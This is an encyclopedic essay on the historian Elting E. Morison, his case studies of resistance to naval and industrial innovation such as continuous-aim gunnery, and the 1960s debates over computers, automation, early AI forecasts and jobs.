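# Elting E. Morison on computers, automation and the pace of change

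## Morison, his 1966 book and the computers of his day

Elting E. Morison (1909–1995) was an American historian of technology who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His book *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966) collects historical cases of what happens when a new machine or process arrives in an organization with settled habits. Most come from the nineteenth century, and they lead up to the computer, which American industry had been buying for little more than ten years when the book came out. Morison thought people had built a system of machines they might be unable to control, and he wanted to know how a society could organize its adaptation to it.

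### Career

Morison grew up in Milwaukee, in a family with two centuries of history in New England. One grandfather was a clergyman, and a great-uncle, George Shattuck Morison, was among the country's leading bridge engineers. *Elting E. Morison* (Marx, Moses and Hughes, 1996) is a set of three memorial essays. In it, Leo Marx, a historian of American culture and Morison's colleague at MIT, traced to this ancestry Morison's insistence that technical power is a means and should never displace the ends it serves.

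Morison gave a plainer explanation of how he came to the subject in an interview at the age of 75, Invention & Technology's *Technology and the Human Dimension*. He said that he had been a political historian of the years 1789 to 1865 and that teaching at MIT turned him toward machines. His account leaves out an earlier step, *Admiral Sims and the Modern American Navy* (1942), which he published four years before he arrived at MIT. The book is a life of his father-in-law, William Sims, the officer who brought a new method of gunnery into the US Navy. The gunnery episode became the subject of the first and most famous of Morison's studies of technology.

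Morison joined MIT in 1946 as an assistant professor of English, according to the MIT News obituary *Professor Elting E. Morison dies at 85*. He helped write the Lewis Commission's 1949 report, MIT's plan for its postwar future, which proposed a School of Humanities and Social Science among other things. Joel Moses, MIT's provost in 1995, called Morison a principal author and thought the quality of his prose was a key reason for the report's influence. Moses had never known Morison, so his assessment rests more on Morison's reputation at MIT than on firsthand knowledge.

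From 1948 Morison directed the project that produced eight volumes of Theodore Roosevelt's letters. In 1950 he took a leading part in Project Troy, a study for the State Department on how to reach the Russian population by radio. The group included a physicist, a psychologist, an anthropologist, an economist and an electrical engineer. Morison later told MIT's president that Troy had not changed the course of history but had given its members "the best possible liberal education for the world they were living in."

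Morison then became professor of industrial history at MIT's School of Industrial Management, later the Sloan School, where he ran a program on the history of technological change. He still held that title when he lectured at Harvard in February 1964, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Social Sciences Hold Key to Control Of Technology, M.I.T. Professor Says*. In 1966, the year his book came out, he left for Yale to become professor of history and American studies and master of Timothy Dwight College. He returned to MIT in 1972 as Killian Professor. In Marx's half-joking account, the new president, Jerome Wiesner, and his provost were looking for someone to plan what became the Program in Science, Technology, and Society, and realized with dismay that they had recently let the right man go. Morison published his second book on technology, *From Know-How to Nowhere*, in 1974.

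### The book

*Men, Machines, and Modern Times* began as a series of lectures that Morison gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1950. Caltech's magazine, *Engineering and Science*, printed one of them that April. In its review of the book, *Engineering and Science* (1966) called this lecture the most popular article it had ever run and said that requests for reprints were still coming in. The lecture is about continuous-aim firing, in which a gunner keeps the gun on the target throughout the ship's roll, and the US Navy's resistance to it. It appears in the book as "Gunfire at Sea" and sets the theme for everything after it.

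The lecture also contains the best statement of Morison's method. Morison (1950), in *A Case Study of Innovation*, gave two reasons for choosing a navy. One was that a navy resembles a society "placed under laboratory conditions" because it is limited in size, neatly ordered and fairly well sheltered from random influences, so a historian can see where a change takes effect and what it disrupts. The other was that a way of aiming a gun stays the same while people argue about it, whereas rival parties can distort Marxism or Freud's views to suit themselves, and then the historian is no longer tracking one innovation. Morison kept this preference all his life, telling *Invention & Technology* some 35 years later, "I like the small case."

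That method has an obvious weakness, since a modern economy is neither small nor sheltered. The other cases partly address this. MIT Press's description of *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966) lists them after the gunnery story as the *Wampanoag*, a new model of naval steamship from the 1860s; the troubles that met the pasteurization of milk; and the development of the Bessemer process for making steel. Two of the four cases come from the same navy, but the others concern public health and private industry, where no admiral or president could settle the matter by an order. The 235-page book then turns to the computer and closes with a chapter of proposals.

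Morison asked whether people, having brought so much of nature under control, "can now manage the imposing system" they created to do it. Marx quotes a shorter version from Morison, "how to organize a technological world we can live in." Marx ties that wording to the 1974 book, but the concern is the same, and MIT News, reporting on a 1995 symposium in Morison's memory, says Marx named it as Morison's chief concern. Morison judged technology by what he called the human dimension, meaning that it should fit and serve human needs and capacities. As early as 1950 he had written that peace of mind, if not salvation, seemed to depend on becoming an "adaptive society", one able to take up new machines, rather than block them, without falling into disorder. He called the phrase excellent and credited it to someone he did not name.

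Managers and engineers were among the first readers. C. F. Braun, an engineering company in Alhambra, California, had issued the gunnery essay separately in 1950, and the Academy of Management later gave the book its McKinsey Award. MIT Press sold the first edition for $5.95 and published a paperback in March 1968. A French edition, *Technique et tradition*, appeared in Paris in 1970. In August 2016 MIT Press published a 50th-anniversary edition with a foreword by Rosalind Williams, a historian of technology at MIT.

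### What a computer was

In the early 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines owned by institutions. The usual point of comparison was ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, which was in service from 1946 to 1955. According to a retrospective essay in The American Interest, it weighed 30 tons and covered a larger area than two small suburban houses. At first its memory could hold only 20 ten-digit numbers.

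By 1961 a firm could buy a computer much smaller and more convenient than ENIAC. The trade magazine Computers and Automation (1961) carried a story about a salesman who heard on a Friday evening that a missile company in Los Angeles needed a computer quickly. On Monday he parked a moving van outside its offices with a $78,000 Alwac III-E on board, walked in without an appointment and asked where they wanted it. The machine, which weighed 3,000 pounds, a twentieth of ENIAC's weight, was running within two hours. The seller supplied the story, so it may be exaggerated. Storage had grown even faster than the machines had shrunk. The same issue describes a new tape system that could store the text of 190 books of 300 pages each on one reel, compared with 17 for the most popular systems. Tape is slower to access than working memory, so its capacity isn't directly comparable with ENIAC's twenty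 numbers, but the change in scale is real.

Estimates of the number of computers in the United States in the mid-1960s differ. Time's April 1965 article *Technology* gives 22,500 for 1965, four times as many as in the rest of the non-communist world, and fewer than 100 for 1951. The American Interest gives only about 16,000 for the mid-1960s. Neither explains its count, and the figures may differ because of the exact year or which small machines were included. Either figure implies at least 160-fold growth since 1951. Alan Perlis, who directed the computation center at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, said in 1961 that American universities had more than 100 computers, up from fewer than 25 in 1955, and that the numbers in industry and government had grown faster.

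Much of the work was clerical. Connecticut had just put its 1.2 million motor vehicle registrations on a computer. If a witness to a hit-and-run in New Haven remembered a green sedan of some cheap make, said the firm that built the system, the police could use the computer to run through every such car in the area in moments. The Department of Defense kept a catalog of 3.5 million supply items on tape so that its agencies would stop buying things the government already owned. Other jobs were scientific. At the American Can Company, a computer took half an hour to do calculations on data from animal feeding tests that had taken a person a full day by hand. According to Time, computers did more than 700 distinct tasks, including routing long-distance telephone calls, controlling the flow of electric power, checking income tax returns and reading the figures on bank checks.

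The country could no longer easily do without some of these jobs. Time wrote that if every computer failed at once, factories would shut down and most telephones would go dead. It also wrote that without computers, banks would have to hire every American woman between 21 and 45 to handle the checks expected by 1970. The magazine gave no calculations for either claim. Still, a telephone network that routed its calls by computer did depend on the computer, and that sort of dependence concerned Morison.

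Time reported that computers had taken over management decisions that turned out to be routine and repetitive, but that they had no independent judgment or imagination. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, observed that a computer could calculate a trajectory to the moon but not tell a man's face from a woman's.

Few people saw a computer at work, and fewer understood one. The machines stood in air-conditioned rooms with their own attendants. Perlis complained that many universities taught programming only in short after-hours courses, without credit, as if the computer were one more shop tool. Morison told Invention & Technology that a visitor to the Chicago World's Fair in the 1890s could watch a steam engine and understand what it was doing, but with a computer "it's very hard to know what's going on inside it."

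### What "automation" meant

"Automation" was a newer and looser word. The American Interest credits its modern meaning to John Diebold, a business consultant whose *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* appeared in 1952. For Diebold, automating a factory meant redesigning the whole process, the machinery and sometimes the product itself around automatic operation, rather than adding a few new machines to the old line. The core technique was feedback, in which a sensor, such as a thermostat or a photoelectric cell, measures what the machine is doing and sends the measurement to the controls, which correct the machine without an operator. Some steel-rolling and canning plants worked this way by 1950.

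Specialists still disagreed about what "automation" covered. In the April 1961 issue of Computers and Automation, Victor Paschkis, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, argued that five of the six reasons Diebold had given for automating amounted to cutting production costs. He thought the sixth, better information for decisions, belonged to computation, which he considered separate. In his view, automation proper always meant making something with less human time. Diebold replied that any technical advance saves labor, so this definition didn't distinguish automation from other advances. He said it also obscured much of what organizations wanted from the technology, such as more uniform products, faster figures for managers, long-range weather forecasts and the diagnosis of heart disease before an attack.

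The dispute affects how we read Morison, because most of the country's computers had little to do with automation as Paschkis used the word but were central to it as Diebold used it. The broad sense suits the period better. In that sense, automation is the use of machines, including computers, to run or control work that people had done or supervised. It covers both the self-correcting rolling mill and the Connecticut registry.

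It also covers the industrial robot, though robots were a very small part of it. An American in 1966 was far more likely to encounter automation through a monthly bill than through a robot. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant near Trenton, New Jersey, where it lifted red-hot door handles off a line and dropped them into cooling liquid. The workers were glad to be rid of the job, but few manufacturers wanted a Unimate because labor was plentiful and the machine was expensive and unproven.

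Morison had some of the leading figures in computing close at hand. In the spring of 1961, his school at MIT marked the university's centennial with eight lectures on "Management and the Computer of the Future", funded in part by IBM. Greenberger (1962) collected them in a book later retitled *Computers and the World of the Future*. Herbert Simon of Carnegie lectured on the computer simulation of human thinking, and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, was among the discussants. Morison was scheduled to discuss a different lecture, "Scientists and Decision Making" by the English novelist and critic C. P. Snow, with the mathematician Norbert Wiener on May 5. That subject was closer to his own work. Morison came to the computer as a historian who had already studied gun crews and steelmakers, and he wanted to understand how people and their institutions behave when a new machine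 arrives.

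## What earlier machines taught Morison about resistance to change

Morison's view of resistance rests mostly on one episode, the arrival of continuous-aim firing in the US Navy between 1900 and 1902.

### Aiming a gun on a rolling ship

Before 1898 a gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired the gun, estimated the range and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the matching angle. As Morison describes it, the pointer then left the barrel alone, looked through open sights like a rifle's, and waited for the ship's roll to bring them onto the target. He could fire only at that moment, however fast his crew loaded. He had to decide to fire just before the sights reached the target, to allow for his reaction time, which differed from man to man and which each pointer learned by long practice. A few guns had telescope sights, but these recoiled with the barrel and hit the pointer in the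 eye, so pointers used them only to estimate the range, if at all.

In 1898 Percy Scott was captain of HMS *Scylla*. During target practice on a rough day he noticed that one gun pointer was shooting better than the rest. Without realizing it, the man was working his elevating wheel back and forth, which partly canceled the ship's roll. Scott thought he could train every pointer to do this deliberately. He changed the gear ratio so that a pointer could move the barrel fast enough to follow the target through the whole roll, and he remounted the telescopes so that the recoil no longer reached them. For daily practice he rigged a small target at the muzzle, which a crank moved up and down, and fitted a small-caliber rifle into the breech for the pointer to fire at it.

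None of the main parts of continuous-aim firing was new. Rifled guns had been on ships for at least forty years, and an American officer, Bradley Fiske, had put a telescope sight on one in 1892. Fiske also sketched the possibility of continuous-aim firing that year, but his commanding officer condemned the sight as useless, and Fiske moved on to a range finder. Morison suggested, "with some reservations", that Fiske moved on because he enjoyed designing devices and lacked the sense of social necessity that would have made him fight for one.

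### Silence, rebuttal and abuse

William Sims had that sense, though he invented nothing. He was a lieutenant on the Navy's China station when he met Scott in 1900. With Scott's help he modified the gear on his own ship, and within a few months his gun crews were setting records too. Over two years he sent Washington thirteen long reports in which he gave the British scores and his own, described the equipment and training, and explained why American elevating gear and telescopes needed changes.

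At first the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, and the Bureau of Navigation filed the reports without answering and forgot them. Cockroaches ate parts of some. Sims then used deliberately shocking language and sent copies to other officers in the fleet, so that officials in Washington had to reply.

The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance argued that American equipment was about as good as British equipment, so any fault must lie with the men, whose training was the responsibility of the ships' officers. He also argued that continuous-aim firing was impossible. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, since better training could not explain British success with a method that no crew could carry out. Morison replied that the claim about equipment was true of the standard British gear but not of the gear Scott had modified.

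The bureau based its claim of impossibility on an experiment in which five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. But the bureau ran the test on solid ground at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to swing a heavy barrel from rest. At sea the ship is already turning, and by Newton's first law the barrel tends to keep pointing where it was while the deck tilts beneath it. The pointer has to help overcome the drag of the mounting and gears, which takes much less force. Scott's ships and some American ones were already using the method when the chief wrote that it couldn't be done.

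After that the argument became personal. Officials wrote on Sims's reports that other officers were just as loyal and far less difficult, and they called him a crackbrained egotist and a falsifier of evidence. Morison concedes that Sims invited some of this. In response, Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant. Late in 1902 Roosevelt brought him home and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he held for the remaining six years of the administration. Morison writes that Sims left the post famous as "the man who taught us how to shoot."

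### How much the shooting improved

Morison gives two results to show the size of the change. In 1899 five ships of the North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away, and together they hit its sails twice. Six years later one gunner made fifteen hits in one minute at the same range, on a target 75 feet by 25. The squadron made one hit for every twelve and a half minutes of a ship's firing, so the gunner's rate was nearly 190 times as high. Morison also cites a 3,000 percent increase in accuracy, which would be about 31 times the earlier level, so the two figures must measure different things.

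The comparison is uneven because it sets a squadron against one man, presumably an exceptional one, and the targets were different. Morison doesn't say how many guns the ships fired, how large the guns were or what the sea was like. Hits per minute also combine accuracy with speed, so a pointer who no longer has to wait for the roll will score more hits per minute even if each shot is no better aimed. But half of the gunner's hits fell in a bull's-eye 50 inches square, less than 1 percent of the target's area, and that detail does bear on accuracy alone.

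Combat results are a cleaner measure of the old system, though there is no matching figure for the new one. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, American ships fired 9,500 shots at close but varying ranges, and 121 of them hit, about 1.3 percent.

Contemporaries also disagreed about who and what deserved the credit. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute (1909) objected to an account that credited the improvement entirely to one system of training and to the British under Scott. Gears, telescopes, practice and a new inspector with the President's backing all arrived within a few years, and Morison's figures can't separate their effects. The best evidence for continuous aim itself is that scores rose quickly on Scott's ships and then on Sims's, but Morison reports those records without giving the numbers. The improvement was surely large, but it remains uncertain how large it was and how much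 of it came from continuous aim.

### Identification

Some reasons for the resistance were obvious. Sims was an obscure junior officer 8,000 miles away, he was criticizing equipment to the men who had designed it, and the Navy had just won a war with the old gunnery. Morison thought another cause mattered far more. A navy is a society as well as a fighting force, and it builds its routines, ranks and loyalties around its weapons. The Navy had already absorbed forty years of new engines, armor and shells. Its officers sensed that a new way of shooting would change their lives again, and Morison says they were right "in their terms." After 1902 shipboard routines, ship design and fleet tactics all changed. The gunnery officer, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became one of the most important men aboard, and promotions soon reflected this.

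Morison called this attachment identification. People come to treat a device, a routine or a group as part of who they are, so its replacement feels like a personal loss. He thought some of Sims's opponents identified with their equipment and others with an inherited way of life, while Sims identified with rebellion. Sims wanted to improve gunnery, but Morison believed he was also rebelling against tedium and low rank. Morison also thought Sims's militancy made it hard for self-respecting opponents to give way without looking weak or wrong.

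Morison's explanation is notably fair to the losing side, considering that Sims was his father-in-law. But he infers the motive more than he documents it. He says the protective feeling influenced the officers even if they did not recognize it, which makes the claim hard to disprove. Wounded pride among the designers would explain much of the same behavior.

Morison was most troubled by how the dispute ended. The Navy had failed to settle it, so a President from outside the service had to impose the answer, and the bitterness never went away. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval historian and strategist, had said that no military service could reform itself, and Morison wondered whether the same was true of any society. He tentatively suggested attaching people's loyalty to something larger than their own part of the work. Any group, whether a family, a factory or a school, should define its "grand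 object" and make sure every member knows it. An officer devoted to national defense, rather than to a particular sight or gear, would then more easily accept a better one.

### Steel, milk and a fast ship

Morison's evidence for this remedy came from steelmaking. Between 1864 and 1871 ten American companies took up the Bessemer process. Nine brought over English workmen who already knew it. The tenth, the Cambria Company in Pennsylvania, trained local farm boys. The companies with English labor led at first, but the process kept changing, and the experienced men resented every change to the methods they had mastered. By the end of the 1870s Cambria was far ahead of all its competitors.

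The case shows that skill in last year's new method can itself become an obstacle, which the gunnery story does not show. It is weaker as support for the grand object. Morison says the farm boys cared more about making steel than about any one way of making it, but he doesn't report that Cambria's managers taught them to. They may have been new to the trade, which would make the lesson one about hiring. And one company out of ten could have pulled ahead for many other reasons.

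In the dispute over pasteurization, the heating of milk to kill germs, nobody had the kind of authority over all the parties that Roosevelt had held.

The warship *Wampanoag* did everything its designer promised, but the Navy made little use of it. Benjamin Isherwood, the Navy's engineer in chief, planned it during the Civil War to hunt enemy merchant ships. On trial in 1868 it reached 17.75 knots, about three knots faster than any speed then known at sea, and averaged 16.6 knots for 38 hours, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the ship. A year later a board of officers declared the engines unsuitable for a warship and recommended removing four of the eight boilers and fitting a smaller propeller that would suit the ship better under sail. The Navy took out the boilers and sold the ship in 1885.

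The board wrote its report in an injured tone, remarking on the wisdom of consulting experienced naval minds instead of ignoring them. Isherwood had overridden the other bureaus to get his narrow hull, and the Naval Institute's history suggests that animosity influenced the verdict. But the board also had practical grounds. Coal was expensive, and the Navy had no coaling stations in the Far East, where American commerce most needed protection. The University of Houston's *More on Steam Warships* adds that the engines, boilers and coal left too little room for the crew and supplies. In a later American Heritage article, *Inventing a Modern Navy*, Morison instead stressed that nobody knew what to do with such a ship in peacetime, since the country had not decided what its navy was for.

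### When resistance is right

Later writers have mostly read the gunnery story as advice for innovators. iRevolutions' *From Gunfire at Sea to Maps of War* recommends it to people developing new tools for humanitarian work, after Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, told its author to read it. Acquisition Talk's *The process of military innovation* (2021) cites it in a discussion of defense purchasing and says the method improved gunnery a thousandfold, far more than the 3,000 percent Morison cited. A talk on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog credits Sims with the discovery, which Morison attributed to Scott and an unnamed sailor.

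That reading of the story is misleading because Morison chose his cases after the results were in, and everyone now knows that Sims was right. An officer who ignored, rebutted and then insulted the promoter of a worthless gun would have followed the same three stages, but historians would have had little reason to write about it. The stages therefore describe how an organization resists but don't show whether the new thing is any good. Hindsight can also be wrong about what is obsolete. Morison mocked a late nineteenth-century manual on repelling boarders, and a reader replied, in American Heritage's *Not Yet Obsolete*, that the crew of a US destroyer escort had fought off boarders from a German submarine in the Second World War.

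The 1950 essay has no real answer to this problem, but the later article comes close to one when Morison describes naval innovations that deserved more resistance than they met. In 1843 Gilbert Thompson, a lawyer whom the secretary of the Navy had made engineer in chief, wanted to run a steamship's smoke pipes through the housing of its paddle wheels. Charles Haswell, the Navy's first engineer, called the idea absurd. Thompson had it built anyway and invited the cabinet to watch, but nothing worked. The investigators blamed Haswell for lighting the fires with material that wasn't flammable enough. Lieutenant Hunter's horizontal paddle wheel used up three ships and six years before the Navy accepted that it did little more than churn water. Captain Stockton's great gun for the *Princeton* exploded and killed six people, including the secretaries of state and the Navy.

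Of these men, E. N. Dickerson, a civilian engineer, fits the lesson of the gunnery case least well. He believed that engines needed only a little steam, because it would expand like a perfect gas. Like Sims, he attacked the Navy's experts and went over their heads. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, powerful friends in Congress got him the contract for one of the *Wampanoag*'s sister ships. The ship was supposed to make 15 knots but never exceeded 8.27. Roosevelt's intervention broke the deadlock over gunnery, but outside force can also settle a dispute in favor of the wrong side.

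Morison concluded that the Navy had needed some control over the impulse to try almost anything. Careful experiments were one form of control. Before building a full-sized vessel, the engineer John Ericsson tested his propeller on a two-foot boat in a public bath. Isherwood spent a decade measuring how steam behaved in working ships and then used the warship *Michigan* as a laboratory. A careful experiment would also have helped in the gunnery dispute, where the bureau's test failed because it wasn't done at sea. A trial on one modified ship would have cost little and settled most of the argument.

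The other control was a clear purpose. Without one, Morison wrote, the Navy of the 1890s tried to increase whatever technology could increase, sometimes making the ship as a whole worse. For example, elevating a 12-inch gun for its greatest range required a turret opening so large that four enemy shells could enter at once and blow up the magazine. In 1890 Mahan argued that a navy exists to command the sea through fleet battles. Once officers accepted this, they could judge a proposed ship by what it added to the fleet, and in 1906 the Navy replaced its mixed batteries with big guns of a single caliber.

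A shared purpose narrowed the argument but did not end it. Mahan himself opposed the all-big-gun ship because he feared that captains who could fire from long range would become reluctant to close with the enemy.

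## Were machines outrunning human control?

In the gunnery dispute, an institution changed too slowly for its machines. Late in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*, Morison considered nearly the opposite fear, that machines as a whole were changing too fast for the people living among them.

### The argument on page 209

The key passage is on page 209, where Morison wrote that the system people had built might have grown so large and intricate, with such an "internal rate of change", that they could hardly "live comfortably and fully within it." Just when people had gained considerable control over nature, they might find that their means of control had become "an artificial environment of such complication that we cannot control it." Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, took this passage as his theme in the memorial essays by Marx and colleagues.

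Morison presented these as versions of one thought, but they contain several claims, and some could be true without the others.

The claim about scale is that the system has grown too big. Years later Morison told Invention & Technology that machinery had created problems of scale "that may be too big for us" and that he didn't know how to shrink them. He had just visited a factory where about 180 people ran a process that 500 to 600 people elsewhere found difficult, and someone had told him about work that put the ideal factory size at 180 to 200 people. This is weak evidence, and it concerns the size of a workplace more than that of a whole technological system.

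Morison called the technological structure "intricate and rather fragile" and thought it could "get out of whack" and badly hurt one group of people. *Time* expressed the same fear when it imagined a day when every computer failed at once.

The important word in the phrase "internal rate of change" is "internal". Morison later gave a good example, a casting company of about a thousand people in which his brother had an interest. Its process went back to ancient Egypt, and until very recently nobody had researched it. By the mid-1980s the company had a technical center with 18 or 20 people, and its welfare depended on them. In much of industry, Morison said, a company had to do extensive research "simply to hold your place in the market." Each company changes because its competitors do, so the pace comes from the system itself, without anyone at such a company deciding that the whole industry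 should change faster.

The irony about control is the most original part of Morison's argument. He restated it in 1969 for a commission on education at MIT. People were no longer like Job, he said, struggling with an almighty God "out there." They had acquired that power themselves, and now "we have to manage the plant." A farmer could blame the weather for a failed crop, but people who live among their own machines have nobody else to blame, even if none of them is in charge.

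In the argument's strongest form, people add each machine for a sensible local reason, nobody is responsible for the total, and the total then determines what the next sensible addition is. This doesn't require a breakdown, a villain or an intelligent machine. The system could do harm even if it ran perfectly, since people might lose the will to control it. Morison told *Invention & Technology* that a structure built only for technical convenience might become a "programmed environment" whose inhabitants grew too dull to try to change it.

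Morison's claim is weakest in its use of the word "control". A steelworker in 1880 had no control over the railroads or the price of rails, and the page 209 passage doesn't show that people in general once had more control over their man-made surroundings than they had in 1966. Morison also hedged, writing that the system "may" have reached this state. In *Provocative and Convincing*, his 1967 review of the book, Hughes endorsed Morison's call for more control over an environment that seemed to defy it. By 1995 he thought "control" was "too aggressive a word" and preferred to speak of designing and shaping. That aim is more modest and probably more defensible, since people can influence a system's direction even if nobody commands it.

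The Harvard Crimson reported that in his 1964 Harvard lecture, Morison compared modern technology to a Frankenstein that threatened to destroy its creator, but also said that "man is not powerless against the process of advancing technology."

### Did computers make it worse?

Hughes counts several essays on the computer in the book. The computer complicates Morison's argument because it was both the hardest part of the artificial environment to understand and the best tool available for keeping track of the rest.

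The Defense Department's catalog, meant to prevent duplicate purchases, shows the computer restoring control over an artificial environment. According to IBM's account in Computers and Automation, the first trial runs indicated that up to 30 percent of the parts in new items were already in the government's inventories. A new missile could have 30,000 parts, and the computer could check all of them in minutes. IBM made the machine and had good reason to praise the result. But people had created the disorder, and nobody could have searched 3.5 million items by hand that fast.

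Connecticut's vehicle registry suggests the opposite. Its builder boasted that a system handling 1.2 million registrations could take on 2 million at almost the same speed, with far fewer extra clerks than such growth usually required. When clerks did all the work, the cost of hiring them limited how large and detailed a registry could become, and the computer loosened that limit. A tool that helps people manage a big system also makes it cheaper to build a bigger one, which may be the best support for Morison's irony in the computing of his day.

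Martin Greenberger, Morison's colleague at the School of Industrial Management, was much more hopeful. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) expected companies to sell computing somewhat like electricity, through terminals in homes, shops and offices. The terminals would record purchases, credit and investments as they happened. He thought this information might one day feed directly into mechanisms that regulated the economy, and that the United States could come "within an arm's length" of stabilizing it. He admitted that computer-run markets joined to computer-regulated credit might sound "more than a bit Orwellian" but thought the potential for good was enormous.

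Greenberger saw more computing as the way to control an unruly economy. Morison's argument raises the question of who would decide the regulating mechanism's goals. Still, when asked about Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who built computer models of industries and later of whole societies, Morison said he was for such models "as instruments of learning", though they were not yet fully refined.

Other people thought the main problem was ignorance, which teaching could cure. Alan Perlis opened MIT's 1961 lectures on management and the computer by arguing that science and engineering students should start programming as freshmen. At Carnegie, 46 students had taken such a course the previous term, and 200 freshmen were taking it that spring. Each student was to write about 20 programs a term. The total, roughly 5,000, was far more than the instructors could grade, so Carnegie programmed the computer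 to grade them. Perlis conceded that there was no good automatic way to identify what a student had misunderstood.

A course meant to help people understand the machine soon depended on the machine, which is a small instance of Morison's irony. The course was still worth having, but someone who can write twenty programs understands only those programs and would need to know far more to understand a telephone network or an economy.

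### Snow, Wiener and Morison

Morison and Norbert Wiener were the announced discussants for C. P. Snow's MIT lecture on scientists and decision making. Their statements on other occasions show where they agreed and differed.

Snow had made his case at Harvard in 1960. In the recording *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, he said that one of the most bizarre features of advanced societies was that "a handful of men in secret" made the cardinal choices without fully understanding them or their consequences. He meant choices that determine whether people live or die, such as the decisions to build the atomic bomb and to use it. He had the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in mind.

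Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Marcos Sueiro Bal, writing about one of Wiener's lectures, describes his attack on "gadget worshiping" and his demand that people use their power for "an end to which we can give a justifiable human value." Wiener illustrated the danger with the monkey's paw, the wish-granting talisman in a W. W. Jacobs story. A couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Like the paw, a powerful machine may do exactly what people ask and still harm them if they haven't thought through what they want.

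All three men thought that technical power had outrun the judgment of the people using it, but they located the failure in different places. Snow saw it in a few officials who faced particular decisions, and his title suggests involving scientists in those decisions as the remedy. Wiener's monkey's paw is about the instruction, which can be wrong even when the person giving it understands the machine perfectly. Morison worried about results that nobody had chosen. A scientist advising the minister might have improved the decision on the bomb, but the internal rate of change on page 209 comes from thousands of ordinary decisions that people in companies and offices make, not ministers.

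Morison was closest to Wiener on purpose. At Harvard in 1964 he complained that universities had worried too little about what people would use new technical knowledge for. The two men differed more on jobs, which were central for Wiener but are absent from Morison's argument on page 209.

### Could a machine think?

Herbert Simon, another of the MIT lecturers, and his colleague Allen Newell thought they had already shown that computers could simulate human thinking, so the open question was how far this would go. Their main evidence was the General Problem Solver, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw. It compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference. If the program can't yet apply the operation, it treats the obstacle as a smaller problem and works on it first. Newell and Simon compared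 the program's steps with what students said while solving logic problems aloud, and found that many of the steps matched.

Simon expected machines to do far more than solve logic problems. The American Interest quotes his forecast that within 20 years they would be capable "of doing any work a man can do." It dates the forecast to 1956, though other writers trace it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. People were still doing most of the work in both 1976 and 1985, when the twenty years would have ended.

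Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, cites a contemporary doubt about machine perception from Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who studied pattern recognition at MIT. They pointed out that a person who picks a pattern out of a mass of data often doesn't know how he did it. The programming methods of the time required a programmer to write down every rule, which was impossible if nobody knew the rules. This objection left open whether a machine might acquire them in some other way.

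Morison's disagreement with Simon and Newell doesn't depend on who was right about any of this. Simon and Newell called the General Problem Solver's method means-ends analysis, and in their experiments a person supplied the end. Leo Marx described the separation of means from ends as the center of Morison's thought, and people still have to choose the ends even when a program is very good at finding means. If Simon's forecast had come true on schedule, Morison's problem would have become more urgent, because people would have had far more means and no clearer idea of what to use them for.

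Robert Fano, who ran MIT's large project on shared computing, thought it pointless to try to stop such work. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 magazine feature that includes an interview with Wiener, Fano compared stopping it to keeping a river from reaching the sea. People could instead build dams and waterworks to control the flow. Morison could have accepted the comparison, but it leaves out the difficulty he saw, because an engineer can build a dam from the bank and Morison thought people were already living amid the changes they were trying to control.

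### The argument about jobs

Most of the public argument was about employment. At a Caltech panel in February 1965, which the college's magazine printed as *Computers and Humanity* (1965), Rader, a General Electric vice president, said that one of the questions people raised most often was whether computers would cause unemployment.

Wiener had given the bleakest answer. In 1950 he called the automatic machine the exact equivalent of slave labor and predicted unemployment that would make the Depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke." He expected office workers to suffer along with factory hands. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjecture.

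John Diebold agreed that automation would put some people out of work, but he rejected the idea that computers would quickly reach every part of the economy. He complained that critics argued from anecdotes because nobody had hard facts about how far automation had spread. In his view people had time to prepare, and he put much of his hope in education. About a third of the unemployed had never gone beyond grade school, and he thought learning to think would help them more than narrow technical training.

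Victor Paschkis had argued against Diebold that automation always saves human time. If he was right, someone had to decide whether people would work fewer hours or receive the gains in some other way. The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, which would have raised the hourly cost of labor by a third and given employers another reason to automate. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers was unenthusiastic, partly because he doubted that Americans would use the leisure "intelligently." He pushed instead for a guaranteed annual wage, so that employers would gain less by replacing workers.

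Bernard Asbell's 1965 book *The New Improved American* was more optimistic. According to Leach's *Technology and Education in an American Eden*, Asbell thought automation would improve human life by eliminating unskilled jobs, and that life would improve further once people learned to trust automation.

The most ambitious statement came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 35 mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists who wrote to President Johnson in 1964. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year for three years while unemployment stayed high, and the committee concluded that machines were displacing workers and would do so faster. It thought the main economic problem was now distributing abundance, and it wanted a guaranteed national income. The committee also asked what people would do with lives free of drudgery, which brought its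 argument about jobs close to Morison's question about purpose.

### How the debate ended

Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in 1966, the year Morison's book came out. It rejected the idea that the economy was about to be transformed: "We dissent from this view." The puzzling unemployment had already disappeared. The commission found that the jump in productivity was less significant than it had looked and had causes besides technology. It also surveyed the 36 largest industries and judged that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the next ten years. Unemployment later fell to 3.4 percent as the Vietnam War expanded, and the debate ended almost at once.

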